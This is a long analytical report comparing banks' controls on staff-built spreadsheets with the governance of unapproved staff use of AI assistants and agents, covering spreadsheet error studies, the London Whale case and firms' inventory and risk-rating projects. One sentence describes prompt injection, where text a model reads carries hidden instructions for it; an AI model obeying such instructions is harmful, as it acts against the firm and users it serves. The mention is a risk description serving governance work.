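# Bank controls on user-built spreadsheets as a model for governing staff use of AI tools

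## User-built spreadsheets and staff use of AI tools

In end-user computing (EUC), business staff outside the IT department build and run their own applications, mostly in spreadsheets. In a bank, these staff may be traders, accountants or credit analysts. An EUC application may be a spreadsheet, a small database, a script or a report. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a spreadsheet at a mid-sized international bank that loaded reports from the trade processing system and the general ledger and compared them, using a 400-line macro (a stored sequence of commands) and a good deal of manual editing.

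Financial firms have had end-user computing (EUC) since personal computers reached office desks in the 1980s, and supervisors and auditors have pressed them to control it for nearly as long. Staff at these firms now use AI tools for their work, often without telling anyone, and some people in the industry propose governing that use with the controls developed for spreadsheets. Whether this can work depends partly on why staff bypassed the IT department.

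### Why staff build their own tools

Writing software was once a job for professional developers. McGeady and McGouran (2009) say this changed with the personal computer and programs such as Excel and Access, which let people with little or no training build increasingly complex applications. Their paper, *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*, is an account from a division of Ireland's AIB Group.

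The most obvious reason users build their own spreadsheets is to save time. According to *Reducing the Risk of Spreadsheet Usage* (2009), they can build one faster than they can explain what they need to an IT professional and wait for it. At the bank that Chambers and Hamill studied, the queue for IT development work was long and the business was growing quickly in complex financial products, so the core systems were always behind. Departments elsewhere had similarly bought their own computers to depend less on central data processing, as the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, observed in 1996.

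Croll (2009), in *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse*, reports a series of talks that an official of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, gave between 2003 and 2007. The official described a "budget paradox" in which a firm could never find the budget for an IT project that the business wanted, which implied that it could not afford the work, yet a salaried employee could always find the time to build the tool, which implied that it could. The employee's hours did not appear in any IT budget, and nobody managed the result. The builders also had little reason to test or document their tools, since they wanted the answer and regarded time spent on the tool as lost.

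Slow IT is only part of the explanation. Chambers and Hamill also found staff putting considerable manual effort into reports that the core systems could already produce, but nobody had checked. Some of this was habit, which a shorter IT queue would not have changed.

Staff then come to depend on a spreadsheet gradually. In the FSA official's account, someone builds a one-off spreadsheet, finds it useful and keeps it. The task becomes routine and dull, so the builder hands it to a lower-paid colleague who does not understand the calculation and can only follow the instructions literally. By then the spreadsheet has several users and runs on a regular cycle, and its operator cannot tell when its answers are wrong. It may well have become a critical application, meaning an EUC application whose failure could affect accounts, regulatory reports, customers or a core business function. Croll describes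 a large investment fund that kept its 2008 year-end profit and loss statement and balance sheet in a complex spreadsheet that nobody had formally tested, documented or protected. Some large losses have come from errors in applications that organisations had already come to depend on, usually without anyone deciding that they should.

### What supervisors saw in the 1980s

US bank supervisors adopted a joint policy statement on the risks of end-user computing, and the controls that managers should apply, in January 1988. It was issued by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal bank supervisors agree common standards. The date comes from a later FFIEC press release, *Guidance on Operations and Wholesale Payment Systems* (2004). *Current Banking Circulars*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks,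 dates that agency's own circular on the subject to 25 January 1988. The Federal Home Loan Bank System's *Thrift Bulletin 29* reproduced the statement for savings institutions on 10 July 1989, replacing an earlier issuance with the same contents. The copy that credit unions received, the NCUA's *Joint Interagency Issuance on End-User Computing Risks*, is addressed to the chief executives of all federally supervised financial institutions.

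The supervisors complained that the spread of the new machines "has outpaced the implementation of controls". They said institutions had concentrated on convenience and savings and had often not introduced, or even expected, basic supervision outside the data centre. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, made the same complaint in nearly the same words in *Risks in Computer and Telecommunication Systems* (July 1989). Neither body wanted to stop the practice, and the US text calls end-user computing "a productive and appropriate operational activity".

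It lists six risks:

- incorrect management decisions
- improper disclosure of information
- fraud
- financial loss
- competitive disadvantage
- legal or regulatory problems

Staff used microcomputers as word processors, as terminals connected to other computers, and as computers in their own right. The supervisors worried most about the last use, because the user often wrote the program as well as running it, sometimes on data copied from the main databases. Managers relied on the results for decisions about strategy and customers, as they did on mainframe output, so the results needed just as much control. The supervisors also saw that one person often developed, tested, installed and ran a set of programs, and that the institution might be unable to use them once that person left.

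An appendix gives recommended controls under ten headings. Institutions should have written policies and make someone responsible for monitoring what staff acquire and use. They should test new programs rigorously and build them so that someone other than the original developer can maintain them. After any change, they should retest the program and record what changed, why, and who changed it. Other headings cover documentation, checks on data as it enters the system, physical security, passwords and backups. Where a program has a direct monetary effect on the institution or its customers, one person may have to enter the information and another review it after processing. Internal audit should check all of this independently, and examiners would assess the institution's policy in their regular reviews.

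Most of what banks later did about spreadsheets is already here. Two things are missing, a list of the tools and a formal way of grading them, and the bank projects of the 2000s put much of their effort into exactly those. The regime that emerged has four main parts:

- **Inventory:** the firm's list of tools in use, with an owner, a purpose and a risk rating for each.
- **Risk rating:** the grade given to a tool or a use, which decides how strict its controls must be. It rests largely on materiality, or how much harm would follow if the output were wrong.
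- **Change control:** rules that require staff to record, test and get approval for changes to a tool before they use it.
- **Independent review:** checking by a competent person who did not build the tool or produce the work.

Banks run a separate and heavier regime, model risk management, for the quantitative models behind their decisions, which specialists list, validate and monitor.

The 1988 statement lasted until the FFIEC rewrote its examiners' handbook. According to a note on the archived bulletin, three booklets replaced it, on information security (January 2003), business continuity planning (June 2003) and operations (August 2004). The FDIC's *Updated FFIEC IT Examination Handbook* announced in 2021 that a booklet on architecture, infrastructure and operations had replaced the operations booklet. End-user computing thus no longer had its own statement and fell under general IT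 guidance, where the usual term is now "shadow IT", meaning technology that staff use without the IT department's approval. The CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, draws on the 2021 booklet when it warns of security weaknesses and lost data from such technology.

### AI assistants, AI agents and unapproved use

The newer tools run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An AI assistant is one such tool that answers requests in ordinary language. For example, a relationship manager at a bank can give one a 40-page client document and get a summary in seconds (Davison, 2026, *Shadow AI is the new shadow IT*).

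An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions through software tools, usually with its user's access rights. Mark McClain, head of the identity security company SailPoint, told the compliance software firm ISMS.online that an agent handling loan origination might gather financial data, analyse the applicant's credit history, prepare terms and write to the people involved. An assistant would leave each of those steps to the loan officer.

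Unapproved AI use, or shadow AI, is staff use of AI tools for work without the firm's approval or oversight. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* defines it similarly. Typically, an employee pastes client data into a public chatbot to finish a report sooner, or forwards work email to a personal account to use its AI features. An approved AI tool is one that the firm has contracted for, configured and permitted for stated uses, so the same assistant can be approved for summarising internal policies but not for drafting credit decisions.

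### The argument from spreadsheets to AI

The case for reusing the spreadsheet regime rests on a likeness between the two kinds of tool. Its steps are these:

1. Staff turn to AI tools for the reason they turned to spreadsheets: the official systems are too slow or do not do what the work requires.
2. They do so without oversight from IT or risk staff, as they did with spreadsheets.
3. The firm comes to depend on the results, as it came to depend on spreadsheets.
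4. So the controls that firms applied to spreadsheets should work for AI tools.

The first premise is sound. Davison's explanation of unapproved AI, that people find workarounds when official tools are slow, clunky or unfit for the job, is much like the one in the spreadsheet papers. The second premise needs qualifying. Banks supplied Excel but did not control what staff built with it, whereas with unapproved AI the firm often has not supplied the tool and may have no contract with the company that runs it. The third premise is more of a forecast. Davison's examples are a client summary, a risk scenario and a draft reply to a regulator, which are single tasks that a firm could do without tomorrow, though spreadsheets started that way too.

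Even if all three hold, the conclusion also requires that the controls worked on spreadsheets, and that they worked because of features that spreadsheets share with AI tools. People who draw the comparison rarely spell out these two assumptions, though most of the difficulty lies in them.

CIMCON's *Managing the Risks of Shadow AI* makes the boldest version of the argument. CIMCON argues that shadow AI is "not a new problem" because AI applications built by business users are EUC applications, and that firms should discover and manage them with the policies and technology they already have. CIMCON sells spreadsheet-control software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

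Simon Thorne, who works on spreadsheet error at Cardiff Metropolitan University, has no such product to sell. Thorne (2024), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, calls the arrival of generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) "analogous to the introduction of the spreadsheet". Spreadsheets spread because they were affordable, flexible and usable for almost anything. He thinks generative AI is spreading for many of the same reasons, and that it has more uses because it can write programs in many languages. He adds that both are sources of error. The paper therefore supports the comparison between spreadsheets and AI tools, but it gives much less support for governing them with the same controls. Thorne proposes new tests of whether a user should trust a formula that an AI tool has written, including whether the tool can explain the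 formula and whether it gives accurate answers consistently. He does not propose to carry over inventories and change control.

Others accept the history but draw a different lesson from it. Daya, in *AI Agents Are Following Banks' Shadow IT Playbook*, writes that banks "have been through this before" and that most took the better part of a decade to bring shadow IT under control. But he regards an agent as "another participant in how work gets done", and wants a single system that records what every agent may do and what it did. Daya is chief technology officer of Zafin, which sells a platform for such work. Bradley Elliott, chief executive of the compliance software company RelyComply, told Davison that the playbook for shadow IT was to block tools, issue policies and require approvals, and that "it didn't work then".

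The most direct objection is that unapproved AI differs in kind. Leslie Nielsen, head of information security at the email security company Mimecast, told ISMS.online that treating it like shadow IT is "a mistake". Nielsen sees shadow IT as mostly a matter of seeing and controlling which applications staff use, whereas AI adds concerns about the data staff enter, the outputs they get back, and what may happen to the information afterwards. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, a software security company, agrees and points to fabricated but convincing output, AI features that appear inside software the firm has already approved, and prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions for it. Davison calls shadow AI "categorically more dangerous", chiefly because the tools process sensitive data, and sometimes act on it, with no audit trail.

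These critics also have products to sell. Their objection applies more strongly to shadow IT than to end-user computing. The 1988 statement already covered improper disclosure, checks on incoming data and review of results by a second person, so much of Nielsen's second layer is familiar to anyone who has controlled spreadsheets. Spreadsheets are therefore a better precedent than shadow IT in general, though it is unclear whether controls designed for them would work as well for a conversation with a chatbot. US bank supervisors have not settled the matter. Their 2026 guidance on model risk, as quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and refers banks to their own risk management practices.

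AI tools differ from spreadsheets in five ways that could make the comparison fail. A spreadsheet is a file that a firm can find, list and lock, while an exchange with an AI assistant may leave no fixed file. The same request can produce a different answer each time. The vendor can change the model without the user doing anything. Data that staff type into an outside tool leaves the firm. An AI agent can also send a message or alter a record before anyone has looked at its work.

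## How spreadsheet errors turn into losses

For a spreadsheet error to cost a bank money, someone has to make it, everyone who looks at the file has to miss it, and somebody has to act on the result. Researchers have measured the first two fairly well, in laboratories and in audits of working files. They know much less about the third, for which much of the evidence comes from a few public disasters.

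### How often people get a cell wrong

The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain a mistake. In a typical experiment, volunteers build a spreadsheet from a written description and researchers count the incorrect cells. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average rate of 3.9% across 14 such studies with 967 participants. Code inspections in industry find mistakes in about 2% to 4% of program lines, and people make mistakes 1% to 5% of the time in most tasks of similar difficulty, so Panko does not blame the software.

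Many spreadsheet errors are lapses of memory. In one experiment, participants estimated the cost of a wall built by two-person crews over three eight-hour days. More than half of their errors were omissions, nearly all caused by forgetting to multiply by the crew size, the days or the hours. Practice helps less than one would expect. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a comparison in which MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience building spreadsheets did not differ significantly from undergraduates.

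Working spreadsheets are harder to study because someone has to provide them. For *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) asked for important files that had been in use for some time, and collected 50 from a bank, an energy company, two consulting firms and other sources. They trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours as auditors. The auditors ran two checking programs on each file, then read the formulas the programs had not covered.

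Auditors found fault with 1.79% of 270,722 spreadsheet formulas. Much of this was poor practice, such as typing a number into a formula that should refer to a cell. Only 0.87% of the formulas gave a wrong result. The true rate is probably higher, since the auditors could not question the builders, let doubtful formulas pass and could not check most of the input data.

Powell and his co-authors also challenged Panko's earlier estimate of a 5.2% error rate in working spreadsheets. Of the 43 files behind it, 30 came from a single source that had counted the "issues" auditors raised about first drafts. Without that source the rate falls to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets. So the often-quoted range of 1% to 5% covers both finished files, near the bottom, and laboratory work, near the top. The same researchers warn in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* against applying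 laboratory rates to working files uncritically.

### What a 1% error rate does to a whole file

Suppose each of a spreadsheet's *n* formulas has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 formulas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, that is about 63%.

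| Independent formulas | 1% error rate | 2% error rate | 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

*Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the same formula to a set of real spreadsheets and gets probabilities between 78% and 97%.

Treating cell errors as independent is a simplification that matters a good deal, because people write a formula once and copy it down a column, so one mistake fills many cells. In the Dartmouth audit, each mistake affected ten cells on average. The audit found 281 mistakes that produced wrong results, or about one for every thousand formula cells. At that rate, a sheet with 100 formula cells, copies included, has roughly a 10% chance of containing one. The 63% figure applies only if somebody wrote all 100 formulas separately. Published error rates are often unclear on this point, and Pryor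 asks whether they refer to all cells, cells with formulas or unique formulas.

Errors also cluster in particular files. Seven of the 50 workbooks had no wrong results, but if the 281 mistakes had fallen at random on workbooks of equal size, fewer than one in 200 would have had no mistakes. One workbook had faults in 28% of its formulas. Differences in size explain some of this clustering, but a builder who misunderstands the business or designs a file badly will also make related mistakes throughout it.

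Even so, most large spreadsheets contain errors. By Panko's count, auditors have inspected 85 files intensively, usually over several days, and found errors in 94% of them. The Dartmouth figure was also 94%, or 86% counting only wrong results. The error rate auditors find depends heavily on how thoroughly they look. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Panko lists seven audits that together found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The more recent of these audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86% of the spreadsheets they covered.

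*Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), a news item about research led by Pak-Lok Poon, gives the same percentage but calls the errors critical. The Dartmouth auditors counted errors of every size.

### Why checking misses so many errors

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Researchers usually measure error detection by planting mistakes in a spreadsheet and asking volunteers to find them. Panko reports nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the mistakes on average.

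Reviewers find a smaller share of errors when the errors are harder to spot. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a study by Warren Anderson in which 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience found only 37% of the errors, and nobody found them all. They spotted a missing variable 58% of the time, but a number stored as text only 15% of the time.

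Auditing software did worse overall, at 27%, although it was far better than people at the text problem. Planted errors may make such software look better than it is, because people tend to plant simple ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 75 income statements containing mistakes that business students had made themselves. Human inspectors did about as well as in the earlier experiments, but Excel's built-in error check and a commercial auditing program were "almost useless".

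By the same arithmetic, if a reviewer removes 60% of errors, a rate of 1% falls to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one error among 100 independent formulas falls from 63% to 33%. A second reviewer who also removed 60% would bring it down to 15%. In practice the second reviewer would catch a smaller share, because the remaining errors are mostly ones that everyone finds hard to spot. This limits any control in which a person reads finished work, whether a person or an AI tool produced it.

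Proper inspection also takes a lot of time. Aurigemma and Panko estimate that it needs a team of three to five people working about 50 hours each. Software companies spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, partly because faulty programs crash and customers complain. A faulty spreadsheet usually gives a wrong number that looks like any other number. Its builder remembers the mistakes that were found, doesn't know how many were missed, and concludes that the checking works.

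### How much the errors matter

Most errors that survive do little harm. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) examined 25 more spreadsheets from five organisations, this time with their builders' help. Two researchers separately audited each file, discussed every suspicious cell with the file's builder, corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected result changed.

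The builders confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the files. Correcting 47 of them did not change the result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell that happened to hold the right value. Most of the others changed the result by less than 10%, but the largest changed it by more than $100 million.

Some spreadsheet builders knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but left it because they judged the answer close enough. They may often have been right, but the researchers saw no sign that firms took more care where more was at stake, though they did not measure this. One of the best files they saw scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake might give somebody two shifts in a row. At a major financial firm, the spreadsheets that calculated tax liabilities in the billions were hard to understand and prone to error. If the researchers' impression is right, firms cannot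 assume that their critical spreadsheets are in better condition than the rest.

Serious errors seem to affect a small minority of spreadsheets. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, report that two heads of spreadsheet auditing businesses, interviewed separately, gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. Both interviewees sell audits, and their figures come from professional experience with files that clients chose to send them.

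### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) had built positions so large that the press called the trader the London Whale. The bank's management task force published a report on the losses in January 2013 (JPMorgan Chase, *Form 8-K*, 2013), and a US Senate subcommittee published its own in March. Both reports describe a spreadsheet that understated the risk.

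The bank limited its traders partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period in all but the worst few cases. In January 2012 the growing credit portfolio pushed VaR past a limit. Meanwhile, the CIO was preparing a new VaR model, which it had assigned to a mathematician in London. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste the data from one to the next, according to the task force report quoted in *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013).

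The bank's Model Review Group, which checked such work independently, called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable", as quoted in ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). The task force later criticised the copying for lacking "sufficient quality control".

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) wanted its VaR model approved quickly. An internal CIO email from January 2012, among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), urges colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The man who built the model was also under pressure. He worked for the traders rather than for risk managers and had never built a VaR model before, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, but the bank still put the model into use.

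To estimate how much the market was moving, one of the spreadsheet's formulas divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every movement it measured. For example, it measured a rise from 4 to 6 as 20% (2 divided by 10) instead of 40% (2 divided by 5). Smaller market movements imply smaller losses, so the mistake lowered VaR.

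According to an estimate in another January email, the new method would cut the CIO's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million and end the "limit issues". That fall of about a third is the estimated effect of the whole new model, so it does not show how much the formula error alone lowered VaR.

The trading loss had other causes. The face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later because traders kept adding to it. In January one trader wrote that the amounts were becoming "scary", and another email contains an admission that the strategy did not seem to be working. The Senate exhibits also include a chart of other risk limits that the portfolio had breached and a group of documents on disregarded limits. Further emails show that the desk valued its positions at the most favourable prices it could justify, and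 one from March gives the resulting lag in reported losses as $600 million to $800 million.

The spreadsheet therefore helped to suppress one risk warning while the positions tripled. A correct formula would have kept measured risk higher and might have forced an earlier argument about the portfolio. But people who were disregarding other risk limits might well have disregarded this warning too. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted that the task force blamed the spreadsheet only in part.

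The case is also an unusual example of uncontrolled end-user computing, because a specialist built the model and the bank's reviewers knew about its manual process. Finding and listing the spreadsheet would have added nothing. The bank needed reviewers who could refuse to approve the model until someone had automated and tested it.

### Thirty years of public failures

The London Whale is one entry in a list of "horror stories" kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, a body of researchers and practitioners. Thorne and Collins (2026) classified the incidents in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*. They added 28 recent cases to the 101 already listed, removed duplicates and doubtful entries, and kept 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. They used ChatGPT to generate an initial set of groups, then read every case, corrected the groupings and assigned each incident to one of twelve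 categories.

Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data transfer account for 71 of the 121 incidents, and all three kinds occur in every period. In January 1995 an accountant estimating the year's dividend at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion. This turned the loss into a gain and put the estimate off by $2.6 billion, and the fund had to tell shareholders that they would not get a dividend it had promised them.

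Norway's sovereign wealth fund made a similar slip 29 years later. Someone entered a wrong date when calculating the benchmark the fund has to follow, and the mistake cost about $92 million, or about 0.006% of the $1.5 trillion fund. In both cases a competent person typed one wrong value, and nothing in the process checked it against an independent source.

A growing number of cases involve leaks of hidden data rather than wrong numbers. The sender of a workbook may not notice hidden rows, hidden sheets or the source data stored behind a summary table, but the recipient can open them. Thorne and Collins count eight such incidents since 2020 and four in the 25 years before. The worst was at the UK Ministry of Defence, where hidden rows exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants and led to a secret resettlement programme. Westpac, an Australian bank, also disclosed unreleased results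 in 2005 through hidden data in a template.

The increase is probably real, but a count of public cases exaggerates it. More than a third of the incidents on the list date from 2020 or later, and many of the hidden-data incidents come from British public bodies, which must answer freedom-of-information requests and often do so with a spreadsheet.

In a fraud, someone is working to make the spreadsheet look right. John Rusnak, a trader at Allfirst, then a US subsidiary of Ireland's AIB, hid $691 million of losses over four years. He manipulated spreadsheet data and persuaded a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile his paperwork against other records. The scheme came out when somebody noticed that the reconciliation had stopped. Checking his formulas more carefully would have been a poor defence, because he controlled the data that went into the files. Comparing the files with records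 he did not control would have exposed him much sooner.

Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm from a spreadsheet error depends on the importance of the decision that relies on the spreadsheet, and hardly at all on the file's size or the type of mistake. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. Because of a similar kind of error, Snyder County, Pennsylvania, found about $330,000 it had not expected. Other small, simple files in the collection were used to set tax rates, count votes or pay staff.

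The conclusion is sensible and fits the earlier finding that many errors change nothing, but the collection cannot really test it. Cases enter the list because they did visible harm, so it includes almost no important spreadsheets whose errors somebody caught in time and almost no trivial ones with the same errors. The paper acknowledges that near misses, quiet corrections and failures that nobody traced to a spreadsheet are missing. Public bodies are probably overrepresented, since a bank can often keep a costly mistake in an internal file private. The list is therefore good evidence of how spreadsheets fail, but not of how often they fail or what share of the failures happen in banks.

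### Putting a total on the losses

An estimate of how much banks stand to lose from EUC applications would help anyone deciding how much to spend on controls. To estimate this, an analyst has to multiply the number of critical applications by the share with a serious error and by the average loss when such an error does damage. There is little evidence on the share with a serious error and almost none on the average loss.

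If a bank has 1,000 critical applications and the two auditors' figure of 5% holds, 50 files contain a serious error. The total loss would be $500,000 at an average of $10,000 per file, or $500 million at an average of $10 million. Among just 25 spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found individual errors below $10,000 and above $10 million. These amounts were changes in a calculated result, which become losses only if someone acts on them.

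Who pays for such a figure also matters. Commercial auditing firms carried out most of the inspections behind Panko's 94%, on files from clients who had reason to want them checked. Firms that sell audits or control software benefit from a high figure. The Dartmouth researchers, whose 50-file audit had funding from a US government standards agency, reviewed the research and concluded that nobody could yet accurately estimate how common spreadsheet errors were or how much they cost.

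## How spreadsheet controls work, and what two firms found

Firms have had to choose their spreadsheet controls without a reliable estimate of what spreadsheet errors cost them. Two have described their work on controls in detail. Chambers and Hamill describe a control project at a mid-sized international bank, and Turner (2019), in *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy*, describes one at the Wesleyan Assurance Society, a British insurer with about 1,500 staff and £7.6 billion under management. All three authors helped to run the projects they describe, so they had reason to make the results look good, although Chambers and Hamill do explain why the bank's project ended early.

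The bank acted because its external auditors said it depended heavily on complex spreadsheets, particularly for producing its accounts. It replaced the spreadsheet the auditors were mainly referring to, but the general problem remained. Wesleyan had no known spreadsheet failures. It had updated its policy in 2012 because of Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, and later decided it needed more work. It tried a new version in two departments in 2017 and extended it to the whole firm in 2018.

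Two shorter accounts add detail on some of the steps. McGeady and McGouran wrote one from inside AIB Capital Markets. The other, Lemon and Ferguson's *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010), describes a global energy company that had hired their consultancy, Protiviti.

### Policy and scope

The firm first writes a policy that defines what counts as an EUC application, which ones need controls and who is responsible for them. Wesleyan's policy covers any computing that its IT departments do not supply, acquire or support. This includes local databases, reports, mobile apps and some third-party software, though at least 90% of the applications are spreadsheets. At the bank, the Operational Risk department owned the policy, IT owned a separate document of control standards, and Internal Audit enforced both. Each manager was responsible for the applications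 in their own department.

Wesleyan's policy ran to more than 80 pages, so Turner's team divided it by role on the intranet, and managers saw only what they had to do. AIB Group's 2004 policy required business managers to develop critical applications to basic standards, but it was inconsistent about which controls those applications needed and how to apply them. AIB Capital Markets drew up a new strategy two years later.

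Some firms have told staff to stop using "spreadmarts", the private stores of data that analysts keep in spreadsheets. *Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls* (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010) cites surveys in which some 80% of IT professionals wanted to get rid of spreadmarts, while 60% to 80% of the analysts and managers affected thought they were a good solution. Orders from executives to eliminate spreadmarts usually failed to stop them from spreading.

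Strict rules short of a ban may do better. Galletta and Hufnagel (1992) surveyed IT executives at 107 large US companies and found the highest compliance where policies were comprehensive, restrictive and formally monitored. But the executives were judging their own companies, and a department can follow every rule and still produce wrong numbers.

### Listing the applications

The next step is an inventory. Chambers and Hamill sent every manager a template for listing critical applications. Managers recorded each application's name, owner, software, purpose, complexity, number of users and frequency of change, and whether anyone checked it. The team then compiled the answers into one list for the bank.

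The team had to chase managers hard and still could not be sure the list was complete. Some applications were so much a part of daily work that staff no longer thought of them as applications. Several highly critical ones went unlisted because nobody felt they owned them. Managers were also unsure what "critical" meant, so some declared too many applications and others too few.

AIB Capital Markets put more effort into the same method. The project team briefed everyone from the management board down, and each business unit named a contact who recorded 18 pieces of data about each application. The contact then reviewed the list in a workshop with an outside consultant and checked the written result. The division found about five times as many critical applications as it would have placed in the top tier for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting.

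The alternative is to search the network, as Perry (2008) describes in *Automating Spreadsheet Discovery & Risk Assessment*. The firm identifies its file servers and staff computers, and software searches them for spreadsheets, including those inside compressed folders or with the wrong file extension. The software also follows links between spreadsheets, since a spreadsheet that feeds a critical one is itself critical. The search repeats every week or month. Perry says scanning cuts the job from two or three months to two or three days, but Perry worked for Prodiance, which sold the software.

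Wesleyan decided against scanning. It might have had several million files, but only a few were in use and even fewer needed assessment. Someone would also have had to find an owner for each file that needed assessment. Turner thought it more practical to ask the managers, who knew what their departments relied on.

Each method misses different files. Scanning software can find a spreadsheet that everyone has forgotten, but it cannot detect that staff copy one of its cells into a payment system every Friday. A manager knows about the payments but may not mention the spreadsheet. Chambers and Hamill expected scanning to help with the inventory without replacing managers' own declarations. A firm could, for example, scan for files that staff have changed recently and ask managers about any they had not declared.

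Sometimes a firm learns about an application only because somebody mentions it. At Wesleyan, a tip-off led the team to a system that staff ran from a cluster of spreadsheets to make up for the shortcomings of some very old IT systems. The team saw the manager the same day and learned that the only person who could maintain the spreadsheets was leaving within a month.

An inventory also goes out of date quickly because staff constantly create and abandon spreadsheets. The energy company gave owners an online register where they could add applications and update their details, and line managers could see which applications their processes depended on. The bank required managers to consult the head of IT before anyone built a new critical application. This put the application on the list from the start and let IT point out when a core system already did the job.

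### Rating the risk

The bank had a simple test of which applications belonged on the list. An application was critical if it met any one of six conditions:

- Staff used it in financial or regulatory reporting.
- It could change the financial statements by a material amount.
- Managers used it to decide on significant investments or spending.
- Staff used it to operate a core business function.
- It supported decisions that brought in revenue, or might do so.
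- Staff sent it outside the bank.

Chambers and Hamill had considered a scheme from the accounting firm PwC that rates spreadsheets by use and complexity. They rejected it because the bank often handled transactions of more than €1 billion, and at that size even a simple spreadsheet can cause a large loss. Thorne and Collins reached a similar view from the public failures. The drawback of using six yes-or-no conditions is that they do not rank the critical applications, and the last condition could include many trivial files.

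Wesleyan graded its applications. A member of staff who knew the application gave it two scores from 1 to 3:

| Score | Complexity | Materiality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records information, with no formulas | Internal operations or day-to-day decisions |
| 2 | Simple formulas or reformatting | Management reporting or key business decisions |
| 3 | Complex formulas, links to other files, macros or modelling | Financial or regulatory reporting, or private information |

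The same person then answered a series of mostly yes-or-no questions about control, such as whether the application had backups, evidence of testing and protection against unauthorised changes, and whether a second person could repair it. A spreadsheet combined the scores and answers into one of four colours. Blue required no action, and green meant the department should review the application every year. Amber meant it had to fix the faults within about three months, and red meant it had to fix them within a month or by the next time it ran the application, whichever was later.

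While preparing the results for executives, Turner's team added a limit based on impact. If a failure would only be inconvenient, the application could rate no worse than green. An application could rate red only if its failure might lose business, cost money or break the law. This kept trivial files out of the red band, but it also meant that an application could never rate red if its failure would harm only customers or the firm's reputation, however badly staff controlled it.

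In an invented example, an analyst at an insurer uses a workbook every quarter to calculate a figure for a regulatory return. The workbook draws on three other files and runs a macro, so it scores 3 for complexity. It scores 3 for materiality because of the return. At Wesleyan, a department has to follow set steps for designing, building and testing any application that totals 5 or more, and this one totals 6. The workbook is backed up every night, and everyone knows where it is. But anyone in the department can change its formulas, nobody keeps old versions or records of testing, and only the analyst can repair it.

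The workbook would probably rate red. Red files in Wesleyan's pilots scored 3 on one measure and at least 2 on the other. Their main weaknesses were formulas that staff could change by accident and, in some cases, no version control. A wrong return could break the law, so the limit on ratings for low-impact files would not apply. The analyst could quickly save a read-only master copy and compare the working file with it before each use, a fix that moved several of the pilot files to amber. To reach green, the department would probably have to test the workbook, document it and train a second person to repair it. An equally faulty workbook used to plan office seating could rate no worse than green.

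By November 2018 Wesleyan had rated 158 applications:

| Rating | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 5% |
| Amber | 14 | 9% |
| Green | 116 | 73% |
| Blue | 20 | 13% |

Only 22 of them needed fixing, a manageable number, but that count excluded the pilot in Financial Accounting and Solvency Reporting. The pilot had its own controls, and 20 of its spreadsheets were rated red or amber. Accounting Operations, which uses thousands of spreadsheets, had so far submitted a sample of eight.

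The larger doubt is about which departments were assessed. In April 2018 the firm gave a short form to about 200 managers at a meeting. Each had to pick and score their department's most complex or most material process. Of the departments that answered, 108, or 81%, declared negligible risk, and 46 replies reported no EUC applications. The firm took no further action with the 108 for the time being, or, as Turner puts it, "unless they get caught out".

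Many of those managers were probably right, because seven departments held 85% of the applications Wesleyan recorded. But the short form decided which departments had to complete the full assessment, so a manager who underrated the risk had no further work to do. A random check of a few of the 108 departments would have shown how reliable the managers' answers were.

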